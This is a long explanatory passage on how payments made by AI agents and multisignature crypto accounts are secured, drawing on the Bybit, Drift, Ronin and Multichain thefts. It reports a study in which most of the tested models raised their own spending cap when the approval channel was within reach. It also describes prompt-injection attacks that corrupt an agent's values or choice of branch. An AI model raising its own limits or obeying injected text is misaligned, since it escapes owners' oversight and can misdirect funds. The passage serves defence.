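A hidden instruction in the invoice can corrupt the values that the reading model returns, but it cannot add a second payment to the program. If the invoice gives a thief's account number, the rule in the last step stops the payment. If it gives supplier A's real account number but an amount of $900 instead of $600, the payment goes through unless another rule compares the amount with the purchase order.

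CaMeL would not necessarily have prevented the theft of Grok's tokens. It protects a trusted request from untrusted data, but Bankrbot treated the untrusted text as the request. If Bankrbot had passed Grok's reply to a planning model as the owner's request, the model would have planned the theft. Using CaMeL inside Grok might not have helped either, because Grok's task was to restate the message, and its reply would still have contained the order. Bankr would first have needed a reliable way to tell whose requests to accept, such as signed delegation.

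Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. The researchers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks that includes prompt-injection attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The first version of the paper reported 67%, so part of the early shortfall came from the implementation rather than the idea. Owners also have to write and maintain the rules.

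The loss of performance can be much larger when an agent cannot plan its work in advance. Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, applied the same separation to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Such an agent normally decides each click after seeing the result of the last one. The researchers had a trusted model write the whole plan first, with branches for the different screens that might appear. On OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

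They also found an attack that the separation does not stop. A hostile page can change what appears on the screen so that the agent takes the wrong branch of the plan, though it cannot add a step. If the wholesaler's plan has one branch for a new invoice and another for an invoice already paid, a false "unpaid" label could cause a second payment. The agent should therefore check the payment's status in the bank's records instead of on the supplier's page.

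## Several signers and one false display

A false display can mislead people as well as agents. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, even though payments from the account needed approval from several people with separate hardware keys. The signers relied on a web page that showed a different transaction from the one their keys were signing. An AI agent's owner faces a similar risk if the agent writes the description that a person reads before approving a payment.

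### What Bybit's signers saw and signed

The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korean hackers whose activity the bureau calls TraderTraitor. It lists about 50 blockchain addresses that had held stolen assets, and the bureau asks exchanges to block transactions from them. The notice is good evidence of the amount, the date and the culprits, but it does not explain how the thieves obtained the approvals.

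In the generally accepted account, someone had falsified the web page that the signers used, so they saw what looked like an ordinary transaction and approved it with their hardware keys. The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* adds that malicious code had set hidden addresses to receive the funds, and that Bybit's employees noticed a problem only after the transfer.

To see how this kind of theft works, suppose the wholesaler's account needs signatures from three managers. Each has a hardware key, a small device that stores a private key and signs with it.

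1. The first manager opens the wallet's web page, which shows a payment of $4,800 to supplier A.
2. Malicious code in the page prepares a different transaction that pays $480,000 to a stranger.
3. The page sends the stranger's transaction to the manager's device, whose small screen shows only a long string of characters.
4. The manager compares the web page with the invoice, finds that they match and presses the button.
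5. The other two managers do the same with the same page.
6. The blockchain finds three valid signatures for one transaction and pays the stranger.

Each signature is valid only for the transaction that ran, so approval binding worked as intended. The managers may also have been careful, but they checked the wrong text. Three separate keys protect the wholesaler from a thief who steals one or two of them, but someone who controls the page that all three managers read can get all three signatures, so the effective threshold is one.

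### Why another signer would have added little

A fourth manager would have seen the same false page and found that it matched the invoice. Adding signers does not make this failure less likely, because they all rely on the same page.

A signer adds protection by checking something other than the shared page. Suppose each manager independently has a 30% chance of decoding the transaction on another computer and spotting the stranger's address. The table gives the thief's chance of success under different signing rules.

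| Signatures needed | Everyone relies on the page | Each has a 30% chance of noticing, but tells nobody | Each has a 30% chance of noticing and raises the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 of 5 | 100% | 97% | 49% |
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 84% | 34% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 17% | 17% |

The percentages are illustrative, but the second row shows that an account requiring any two of five signers is easier to rob than one with only two signers, both required, because a thief who is refused can ask someone else. If the first signer to notice warns the rest, the thief has to deceive the first two people asked, so the extra signers no longer help. The company therefore needs a rule that a suspicious request stops all signing until someone has investigated it.

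The same reasoning applies when the approvers are agents. Even two models with no errors in common will both approve a bad payment if its description is convincing and they have nothing else to check.

### Approvals collected in advance at Drift

Thieves also used signers' approvals to rob Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, on 1 April 2026. The next day, Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) reported Drift's early estimate of about $280 million. Drift (2026) later put users' losses at $295 million in its recovery plan.

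A group of five people called the Security Council controlled Drift's administrative powers, and any two of them could authorise a change. The attackers obtained two signatures in advance and used them later. Ordinarily they could not have waited, because a Solana transaction refers to a recent entry in the ledger and expires within a minute or two. But Solana also has durable nonces, which replace that reference with a value stored on the blockchain. The signed transaction then stays valid until someone changes the value. (A durable nonce is public and is unrelated to the secret nonce used to compute a signature.)

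Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack* summarises the timeline that Drift published:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Four durable nonce accounts are created, two linked to council members and two controlled by the attackers |
| 27 March | Drift moves to an updated council because a member has changed |
| 30 March | Another durable nonce account is created for a member of the updated council, and the attackers now have effective access to two of the five signers |
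| 1 April | Drift makes a test withdrawal, and within minutes the attackers use the approvals to take administrative control |

The change of members may have undone some of the attackers' preparation, since they needed another durable nonce account afterwards. By 1 April, they had held usable approvals from two signers for two days. Without durable nonces, those approvals would have expired almost immediately.

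BlockSec, a security firm, found that the takeover required only two transactions in quick succession. The attackers then introduced a worthless asset as collateral, inflated its price, relaxed withdrawal limits and took valuable assets through Drift's lending system. No council member had to approve these steps, because the attackers now controlled the rules. The attack took less than two and a half hours, since Drift calculated users' losses with prices from 16:06 UTC, before the attack began, and had frozen the exchange by 18:32.

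The approvals were therefore decisive. Drift found no fault in its programs and no evidence that anyone had stolen the signers' recovery phrases. It is less clear what the signers thought they were approving. BlockSec attributes the signatures to phishing or misleading requests. Cyfrin, another security firm, says the signers used hardware wallets that showed the transactions as raw code, which nobody could realistically check. None of these accounts establishes what the signers' other screens showed, so Drift is a weaker example of a falsified display than Bybit. It better illustrates how a display separate from the computer can still be of little use.

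The attackers had prepared the signers as well as the transactions. According to a report on index.vn, Drift described a six-month operation in which the attackers posed as a trading firm, met contributors at conferences and supplied malicious developer tools. Cyfrin says code shared by the attackers probably compromised one contributor's computer. A council member who received a misleading request may therefore have had reason to trust the sender, the computer or both.

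In June, Drift (2026) reported that the forensic firm Mandiant had attributed the theft to UNC6862, a North Korean group with ties to attackers of other platforms. The FBI also blames North Korea for the Bybit theft, but neither attribution shows that the same people carried out both.

Drift's rules for its relaunch, which Drift set out in an earlier update, address several of these weaknesses:

| New rule | What it might have changed |
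|---|---|
| Signers use a device only for signing | Malicious developer tools on a work computer could not have altered the signing request |
| Signers check the transaction outside the main signing page | A misleading request would have had to pass a second display |
| No durable nonces | The attackers could not have kept approvals for later |
| A delay before critical administrative changes, with alerts | Drift would have had time to stop the takeover |
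| Few people know who the signers are | The attackers would have found it harder to choose their targets |

The delay is probably the most valuable of these, because it can help even after every signer has been deceived. It begins when someone submits the signed transaction, so collecting signatures early doesn't shorten it. But it only helps if someone understands the alert and has the power to cancel the change. The secrecy rule is weaker, because the attackers spent months getting to know the people who worked on Drift.

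Solana's developers are considering a more general remedy. In *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit*, Brooks (2026) reported in November on a proposal to remove durable nonces from the network, with deactivation planned for 2027. Removal would make signing harder for exchanges and custody companies, which use durable nonces to sign with offline keys. Carrying a transaction to an offline device and back can take longer than an ordinary transaction remains valid.

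### Building the description from the transaction

An account needs both approval binding and independent display. Approval binding fixes which transaction can run, but the approver may still have read a false description of it. Independent display means code outside the requesting party's control generates the description from that same transaction.

European payment law provides a precedent. The rule described earlier ties the confirmation code to one amount and one payee, and it also requires the payer to see both while approving the payment. A bank that linked the code correctly but showed the customer a different payee would defeat the rule's purpose. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) applies the same two requirements to agents.

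The researchers, from the company Sports Vision AI, built a gateway called ASU to do the same for an agent's actions. The gateway is fixed program code on a separate machine, and the agent cannot act except through it. If the wholesaler's agent wanted to pay supplier A $4,800, the payment would go through six steps:

1. The agent sends the gateway the payee's account number, the amount and the other details. It may add an explanation.
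2. The gateway puts the details into a standard form and computes their fingerprint. The agent's explanation is not part of the fingerprint.
3. The gateway checks the owner's rules, which may allow the payment, refuse it or require approval.
4. If the payment needs approval, the gateway builds a description from the stored details and sends it directly to the owner's phone. The agent receives only a reference number.
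5. The owner reads the description and approves it with a passkey. The phone signs a message that includes the fingerprint.
6. The agent presents the reference number. The gateway marks the approval as used and sends the payment that it stored in the second step.

The sixth step prevents changes between approval and payment, as Jing's executor did by recomputing the fingerprint. The fourth makes the description trustworthy by listing every recipient and account in the title, giving each value exactly as the gateway will use it, and putting the agent's explanation in a separate box marked as untrusted. The computation takes a few milliseconds, so nearly all the delay comes from the network and the person.

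The European rule covers only the amount and the payee, which is enough for most card payments but not for everything an account can do. The transaction that gave Drift's attackers control did not need to pay anyone, so a display limited to those two details would have had nothing to show. A useful description would have been "gives this address full control of the exchange". In one of the researchers' simulations, harmful requests succeeded 20% of the time when the approver saw only the payee and amount, and 6% of the time when the approver saw every detail.

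Many tools for building agents do not provide either safeguard by default. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten and found none that produced an approval record an outsider could verify. They could test binding in eight approval mechanisms, and in four of them a request could change after approval. AP2's mandates, by contrast, rejected every attempt to change a bound detail. However, AP2's sample display shows the payee's name, while the mandate is bound to the payee's identifier, so a company using AP2 should show both on the trusted surface.

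### The page that asks for the signature

With the gateway, the owner has to trust the page on their phone instead of the agent. A passkey signs a message without showing its contents, so the owner relies on the page to describe what the phone is signing. Someone who took over the page could show one payment and obtain a signature for another, which is the weakness the thieves used at Bybit.

Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge this. They used Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a security protocol, to prove that ASU carries out only what a person approved. The proof depends on three assumptions:

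- The person decides from the trusted description and not from the agent's explanation.
- Only the owner can register the first passkey.
- The page that asks for the signature is honest.

When the researchers dropped any one of these, Tamarin found an attack. Even if the page is dishonest, an outsider can verify which payment the passkey signed. That helps an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't show that the owner saw the payment.

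The third assumption is reasonable when the main danger is a deceived agent. For an account the size of Bybit's, where attackers may spend months breaking into the company that runs the page, the owner needs a second display that does not depend on the first. The most direct solution is a signing device that decodes the transaction and describes it on its own screen. The hardware wallets at Drift had screens but did not show a readable description of the transaction.

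Alternatively, the company can give its signers different displays. One manager might use the wallet's web page, while another copies the unsigned transaction to a computer that runs decoding software from a different developer. If the two descriptions differ, neither signs. A thief then has to make both programs show the same false description. The check takes a few minutes per transaction, which is acceptable for a transfer from a large reserve or a change of administrator but too slow for an agent's everyday purchases.

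### Language models as approvers

Some companies now have a language model approve an agent's requests when no person is available. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine companies in this role. They gave each model the user's task and an agent's request, then asked whether to approve the request. Of the 34 requests, 23 were harmful and 11 were harmless but resembled harmful ones.

Each model saw every request with the agent's own description and, separately, with the description built by trusted code. Another version left the agent's explanation out of the trusted description. Each model judged each version four times, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

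| | Agent wrote the description | Trusted code wrote the description |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 30% | 98% |
| Lowest and highest model | 13% and 52% | 90% and 100% |
| Harmless near misses refused | None | 16% |
| Lowest and highest model | None | 0% and 39% |

The choice of description affected the results much more than the choice of model. The weakest model with the trusted description caught 90% of the harmful requests, while the best model with the agent's description caught about half. An owner therefore gains more by changing who writes the description than by buying a better model.

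Adding approvers would not have had the same effect. In one case, all 15 models approved a harmful request when they read the agent's description, but they all refused it when they read the trusted one. If each model had had an independent 30% chance of catching it, the chance of all 15 missing it would have been 0.7¹⁵, or about 0.5%. In three of the eight categories of harmful request, no model caught anything from the agent's description. Like the display Bybit's signers saw, the description contained no sign of the problem, so a sixteenth model would have approved too.

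In the test, 16% of harmless requests were refused, mostly because of how the researchers built it. They used dummy text in place of real messages and files, and this text appeared in the trusted description but not in the agent's. Of the 103 refusals, 88 cited the dummy text as the reason. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. For a company whose agent made 300 such requests a month, that would mean six wrongly blocked requests instead of 48.

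The dummy text cannot explain much of the improvement in catching harmful requests. Even if every refusal that mentioned it were counted as a miss, the models would still have caught 92% of those requests. But real payments may also contain oddities, such as an unfamiliar abbreviation in a reference line, and a description that includes every detail gives an approver more to object to. The company should test its approver on its own past payments before letting a refusal stop a real payment.

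These results differ from Jing's, in which three models let through about 90% or more of the bypass attacks, but the tasks also differed. Jing asked the models to recognise dangerous commands, while these models could compare a plain list of effects with what the user had asked for. The improvement depends on having something reliable to compare the effects with, which for the wholesaler would be the purchase order in the company's own records. If a false invoice has already changed the order, the trusted description will match it and the payment will probably pass.

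Harmful requests got through most often in a category where some of the false values were plausible, and the models scored 88% there. An attacker who knows the company's suppliers and usual amounts could make more of the values plausible, so the models would probably score below 98% against a determined attacker. The researchers also wrote the test requests and designed the gateway whose descriptions performed well.

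Removing the agent's explanation from the screen changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model, so leaving it there did no measurable harm. These models evidently gave more weight to the trusted details. The approvals were also cheap, at roughly a tenth of a cent per call ($8.48 for about 6,500 calls).

The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how well people would do. A tired employee reading the same description on a phone might miss far more than 2% of harmful requests. The researchers simulated human approvers, but they had to assume how each would behave. One simulated approver compared the description with the task. Harm resulted in 54% of cases when the agent wrote a false description, and in 3% when trusted code wrote the description. Another approver believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, and the rate stayed at 54% even with the trusted description.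 Removing the explanation reduced it to 5%. Until somebody tests real people, an owner should hide the agent's explanation by default, since the trusted description contains the details needed for the decision.

### Approval channels that the agent can reach

An accurate description offers little protection if the agent can give the approval itself. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten models, and most raised their own spending cap at least once when the approval channel was within their reach (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026). *I-HITL*, their paper, proves that guaranteeing a person has approved an action requires a trusted device outside the agent's reach.

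Kodathala and colleagues similarly test any approval step by asking whether someone who has taken over the agent could produce the approval. A "yes" in the agent's own chat fails, because the agent controls the conversation. A passkey on the same computer as the agent may also fail, if the agent can control the software that uses it. Bybit's hardware keys would have passed, since the thieves needed people to press the buttons. An owner therefore also has to ask who can change what the approver sees.

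In their own tests, the researchers found no benefit from a second device. A trusted confirmation window on the agent's computer did as well as the phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the other three differed for an unrelated reason. But the attacker never controlled the computer's display in these tests, which is when a phone should help. For an agent's spending money, a trusted window on the same computer may be enough if a sandbox keeps the agent away from the window. A large reserve justifies a separate device, as does any approval the company may later have to prove to a bank or a court.

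The approver also has to read the requests, and is less likely to do so as their number grows. Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who became more willing to approve with each request in a session of ten tasks. Harmful actions succeeded in 62% of sessions when the gateway never requested approval, 35% when it requested approval for everything, and 31% when it did so only for amounts and new payees. In the last case, most of the remaining harm came from actions the gateway allowed without requesting approval. These figures are not a forecast, because they depend on how quickly the simulated approver became more willing to approve. But they suggest that a wholesaler can let its agent pay familiar suppliers small amounts under fixed limits, and have managers review only new payees, large payments and changes to the limits.

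## Key shares that were not separately held

Bybit's signers each had their own key but still failed together because they relied on the same display. In other accounts, one company or person can reach enough of the keys to make a payment. The stated threshold is the number of signatures the rules require, while the effective threshold is the number of separately controlled parties needed to produce them. The effective threshold was one at both the Ronin bridge in 2022 and Multichain in 2023.

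Both were bridges, which let people use money from one blockchain on another. A bridge locks a deposit on one blockchain and issues a substitute token on the other. The token's holder can later exchange it for the deposit. In *Fantom Foundation Ltd v Multichain Foundation Ltd and another* (2024), the Singapore High Court judge likened the token to an IOU. Algithami describes bridges as points where risk concentrates, because a bridge keeps many people's deposits in one place.

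### How five signatures at Ronin became one

Ronin is the blockchain behind the game Axie Infinity, and the company Sky Mavis developed both. The bridge had nine validators, which are computers that confirm deposits and withdrawals, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. Sky Mavis ran four. Axie DAO, an online organisation tied to the game, ran another. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) and a later post-mortem, Ronin's *Back to Building*, explain how an intruder got from one employee to five signatures:

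1. In November 2021, Sky Mavis had more users than it could handle and asked Axie DAO to help distribute free transactions. The DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign various transactions on its behalf.
2. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.
3. Attackers compromised a Sky Mavis employee, used that access to enter the company's systems and took over its four validators.
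4. From there, they used a Sky Mavis server for free transactions to get the DAO validator's signature.
5. On 23 March 2022, they withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token worth about a dollar, in two transactions.

Fortune (2022) put the loss at around $622 million. The FBI blamed Lazarus Group, which is linked to North Korea. Sky Mavis has confirmed only that attackers compromised one employee. The Block, a trade publication, cited unnamed sources in reporting that the employee was an engineer who had opened a fake job offer containing spyware.

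Ronin's statements are not fully consistent about the fifth signature. They describe five stolen private keys, but also say the attackers abused the server to get the DAO's signature. If the second, more specific description is right, the DAO's key may never have left its validator, and storing it more securely would not have helped.

The theft went unnoticed for six days. Ronin had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and the team discovered the loss on 29 March only because a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. THORChain detected its theft within minutes. The money had already gone by then, but quick detection gives exchanges a better chance of freezing it.

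Ronin closed the bridge on the day the theft was discovered and planned to reopen it three months later, on 28 June. The exchange Binance handled some withdrawals in the meantime. Sky Mavis used a $150 million funding round and its own money to repay users.

### The chance that k of n parties fail

If n parties fail independently, each with probability p, the chance that at least k of them fail is

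P(at least k) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i parties from n. For example, C(3, 2) = 3.

The same formula gives the risk of theft and the risk of an outage. If payments need signatures from k of n parties, a thief has to compromise at least k of them. An outage happens when at least n − k + 1 are unavailable, because fewer than k remain. Suppose each party has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year and, separately, a 1% chance of being unavailable when the owner needs to pay.

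With two-of-two custody, a thief must compromise both parties, so the risk of theft is 0.01², or 0.01%, while the risk of an outage is 1.99%, as calculated earlier. With two-of-three custody, theft and an outage each require at least two failures, so each has a risk of 0.000298, or about 0.03%, the same as for the key split over three clouds.

If one operator runs two of the three shares, a thief who breaks into that operator has enough shares to pay, and an outage there stops payments because only one share still works. The other operator can neither pay alone nor prevent a payment, so its share has no effect on either risk.

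| Arrangement | Theft | Outage |
|---|---|---|
| One party | 1% | 1% |
| Two of two | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of three, with three operators | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Two of three, with one operator running two shares | 1% | 1% |

The last arrangement is more than 30 times as risky as the one above it, although both use the same rules and signatures. Even the owner may not notice the difference without asking who runs each machine.

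The next table applies the same calculation to Ronin's arrangement. It keeps the 1% chances, treats everything Sky Mavis ran as one party, and assumes that the other five validators had separate operators.

| Arrangement | Theft | Outage |
|---|---|---|
| Five of nine, with nine operators | 1 in 82 million | 1 in 82 million |
| Five of nine, with one company running four | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
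| The same, but the company can also obtain a fifth signature | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Eight of nine, with one company running four and no extra permission | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 91 |

Revoking the old permission would have reduced the risk of theft about twentyfold. But an intruder at Sky Mavis would still have needed only one of the other five validators, so the effective threshold would have been two rather than five.

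The last row shows the drawback of Ronin's immediate repair, which raised the threshold from five to eight. An intruder then needed three more validators, but any outage at Sky Mavis would stop the bridge. Sky Mavis had chosen five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network or got stuck, so the risk of an outage was probably higher than the table suggests. The company later admitted to making "some trade-offs" in its race for wide adoption, according to Blockworks' *Following Hack, Sky Mavis Reopening Ronin Bridge With Enhanced Security*.

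Sky Mavis called the small number of validators the root cause and planned to increase it to 21, and eventually to more than 100. Adding validators helps only if other organisations run them. If a majority could approve a withdrawal and one company ran 11 of the 21 validators, an attacker would still need to break into only that company.

### Multichain's nodes and their cloud account

Multichain used threshold signatures. CoinMarketCap, summarising Multichain's documentation, says the nodes work independently and none can sign alone. The Fantom Foundation, a customer that later sued, claimed the user agreement promised nodes "incapable of one-person control".

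In July 2023, Multichain disclosed that all the signing servers ran under the personal cloud account of its chief executive, Zhaojun. Binance's website carries the full statement, and The Block reported the same account at the time. It gives these events:

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May | Chinese police take Zhaojun from his home. The team later learns that the node operators' access to the servers has been revoked |
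| 4 June | His family logs in to the cloud platform from his home computer and lets engineers use that computer to repair two parts of the service |
| 7 July | Someone moves users' deposits to unknown addresses |
| 9 July | Zhaojun's sister moves the remaining deposits in one pool to addresses she controls and calls this "asset preservation" |
| 13 July | Police detain the sister, according to the family |

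The team running the bridge could not use Zhaojun's account, and the police had confiscated his devices. So the team could not reach the bridge's signing servers, but somebody else could still use them to move the money.

An owner normally expects a trade-off between these two dangers, as in two-of-two custody. Multichain had no such trade-off, because whoever controlled one cloud account could both lock out the node operators and reach every machine that signed. Both dangers were therefore as great as if a single party had held the whole key, however many nodes there were.

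It remains unclear who moved the deposits on 7 July. The sister reported a log-in from the Chinese city of Kunming, followed by a series of transfers, but she was the Multichain team's only source for this. The Singapore judge put the amount at more than $127 million, while the Fantom Foundation puts total losses at over $210 million across several blockchains. The judge awarded the foundation about $2.2 million but made no finding on whether the defendants were involved. The defendants did not take part in the case, so most of the facts came from the foundation.

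Verichains' *[VSA-2022-120] Multichain* describes a software flaw that had also reduced Multichain's effective threshold to one, because a single dishonest node could recover the whole key. Multichain fixed it in December 2022, five days after the report. A key copied before the fix would still have worked in July 2023, but nothing in Multichain's description of events suggests that anyone had copied one, and access to the cloud account is a simpler explanation.

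Users could not have discovered the shared account from the blockchain, because a threshold signature looks like any other signature. Some newer services publish more about their operators. NEAR One's *NEAR MPC* describes a signing network with a public list of operators and a count of how many run in verified enclaves. The list makes it easier to check who holds the shares, although two operators on it could still use the same cloud company or administrator.

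### Counting shared control in an agent system

The owner can find an agent system's effective threshold by listing every account, person, supplier and procedure that affects more than one role. For each, the owner works out how many signatures someone could obtain by controlling it and how many would become unavailable if it failed.

Suppose the wholesaler gives key shares to an invoice agent, a payments agent and a review agent, and any two can sign. Each agent has its own server, but all three servers belong to one cloud account. The first two agents also use the same language model.

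| What the agents share | Agents affected | If it fails or falls into the wrong hands | If it becomes unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud account | All three | An intruder can copy the shares | No payments |
| Administrator | All three | The administrator can make every agent sign | Nobody can repair the agents |
| Model supplier | Invoice and payments | One false invoice may get two signatures | No automatic payments |
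| Signing-software updates | All three | A malicious version can reveal every share | Known faults remain |
| Backup of the shares | All three | A thief can rebuild the key | Losing two shares means losing the money |

Any one of these can defeat the two-signature rule, so the effective threshold is one. The owner has to deal with all five because separating the servers, for example, doesn't address the administrator or the backup.

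The cloud account shows how much a partial separation can achieve. Suppose each server has a 1% chance of compromise in a year, and each cloud account has another 1% chance of a breach that exposes every server in it. With all three agents in one account, the risk of theft is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000298 ≈ 0.0103, or 1.03%

Nearly all of this risk comes from the account. With three accounts, each agent's total risk is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, and that is the figure to use in the two-of-three formula.

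| Where the agents run | Risk of theft |
|---|---|
| All three in one account | 1.03% |
| Two in one account and one in another | 1.05% |
| Each in its own account | 0.12% |

Moving only one agent doesn't help, because the account with the other two still contains enough shares to make a payment. It slightly raises the risk by adding another account that someone could break into. If the accounts and servers also have a 1% chance of being unavailable, the outage risks match those in the table.

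Separate accounts also need separate administrators and log-ins. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over the administrator's email might reset the passwords to all three.

After this change, the shared model becomes the largest measured risk. If there is a 0.5% chance in a year that a false invoice deceives both agents that use the model, the total risk rises from 0.12% to about 0.62%. The owner can reduce this risk by giving one of those agents' key shares to a policy engine that accepts only known payees, provided the review agent does not have the same weakness as the remaining agent.

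A software update can remove the threshold even when the operators are separate. On 6 August 2024, Ronin installed a bridge upgrade that applied the wrong vote requirement to withdrawals. According to Three Sigma, a security firm, the upgrade had failed to load the validators' voting weights and left the minimum at zero, so any signature was enough. The wholesaler should update one agent at a time. After each update, the owner should also try a payment with too few signatures and confirm that the account rejects it.

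### Recovery and replacement of shares

Recovery procedures let an owner regain an account after losing too many shares. They are necessary, particularly when every party must sign. Ripple, which sells custody software, describes a system that needs all four of its nodes to sign and keeps encrypted backups. If each node had an independent 1% chance of being unavailable, signing would be impossible 3.9% of the time. Permanently losing one share without a backup could make the money unrecoverable.

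A backup is another copy of the share. If one employee can open the backups of enough shares, that employee can rebuild the key without any agent's approval. The wholesaler should encrypt each backup for a different person and store the copies in different places. Keeping all the decryption keys in a single password manager would undo that separation.

Some recovery routes are accidental. Multichain's node operators could not get into the cloud platform, but Zhaojun's family did, using information saved on his home computer. An owner's list of recovery routes should include saved log-ins, password-reset emails and the cloud company's support desk, if its staff can restore access for someone who claims to have lost it.

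Recovery can't always require as many of the original parties as a payment does, because it exists for cases where too few remain. The owner can instead make it slower and more visible. For example, the wholesaler might let one remaining agent and a company director start a recovery, notify everyone and wait seven days before the new shares work. Any party could object during that time, but cancelling the recovery should require two parties, so that a thief with one share can't block it indefinitely.

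Replacing shares carries a similar danger, because whoever chooses the new holders can choose themselves. After the theft, Sky Mavis planned a dashboard for approving large transactions and adding and removing validators. If one administrator could use such a tool alone, they could add five validators of their own to a bridge that needs five signatures, and then approve any withdrawal. In routine replacements, each new holder should need at least as many signatures from the existing parties as a payment does.

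Temporary permissions should end automatically. Had Axie DAO's permission expired on 31 December 2021, the attackers could not have used it the following March.

### Emergency stops

An emergency stop can limit a theft even after the thief has enough signatures. Ronin had neither an automatic stop nor a useful alarm in March 2022. Its redesigned bridge required 90% of validators to approve withdrawals of $1 million or more and added human review for those of $10 million or more, according to CryptoSlate's *Finally, Axie Infinity’s Ronin Bridge reopens*. It also limited withdrawals to $50 million a day. Over six days, that limit would have kept the 2022 loss to about $300 million, less than half the actual amount.

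The faulty upgrade in 2024 tested these protections. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* (2024) reports that the first withdrawal took about 4,000 ether and a second took $2 million in USDC, each the most the bridge allowed in one transaction for that currency. Ronin paused the bridge about 40 minutes after the first withdrawal, when it still held more than $850 million. The people who had taken the money returned it, and Ronin promised them a $500,000 reward. The limit worked even though the signature check had failed, but without the pause, somebody could have kept withdrawing the maximum amount.

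According to CryptoSlate, an administrator could reset Ronin's daily limit. Unless that change also needed several approvals, an intruder with the administrator's access and enough signatures could have removed the limit before taking the money.

The means of stopping a system should also be separate from that system. Multichain's team wanted to keep people from sending more money, but it could not take down its own website because it had no access to the account that controlled the web address. It had to ask the public to spread a warning.

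An outsider may also be able to block transfers. Circle, the company that issues USDC, can block transfers of it to and from a particular address. The Block's *New York judge grants relief to Multichain liquidators* reports that in October 2025 the judge ordered Circle to keep three addresses linked to the Multichain theft blocked. The liquidators were trying to recover $63 million in USDC, about 30% of the estimated $210 million loss. Circle cannot block transfers of stolen ether. Owners who hold USDC also depend on Circle not to freeze it by mistake.

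Some emergency procedures move money to a supposedly safe address instead of blocking payments. Zhaojun's sister did this with the remaining deposits, and when the police detained her, it became unclear what would happen to them. She may have meant to protect the deposits, but anyone who can move the money alone in an emergency can also steal it. If the wholesaler needs a rescue procedure, it should set the destination in advance, for example a multisignature account with different signers, and require the normal number of approvals to change it.

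The wholesaler could let any one agent or manager halt payments, but require two managers to investigate and lift the stop. A deceived agent might then delay a supplier's payment by a day, but it couldn't use the stop to take money. If false alarms became frequent, staff would be tempted to pay from another account without these checks, so the wholesaler should decide in advance how to make urgent payments during a stop.
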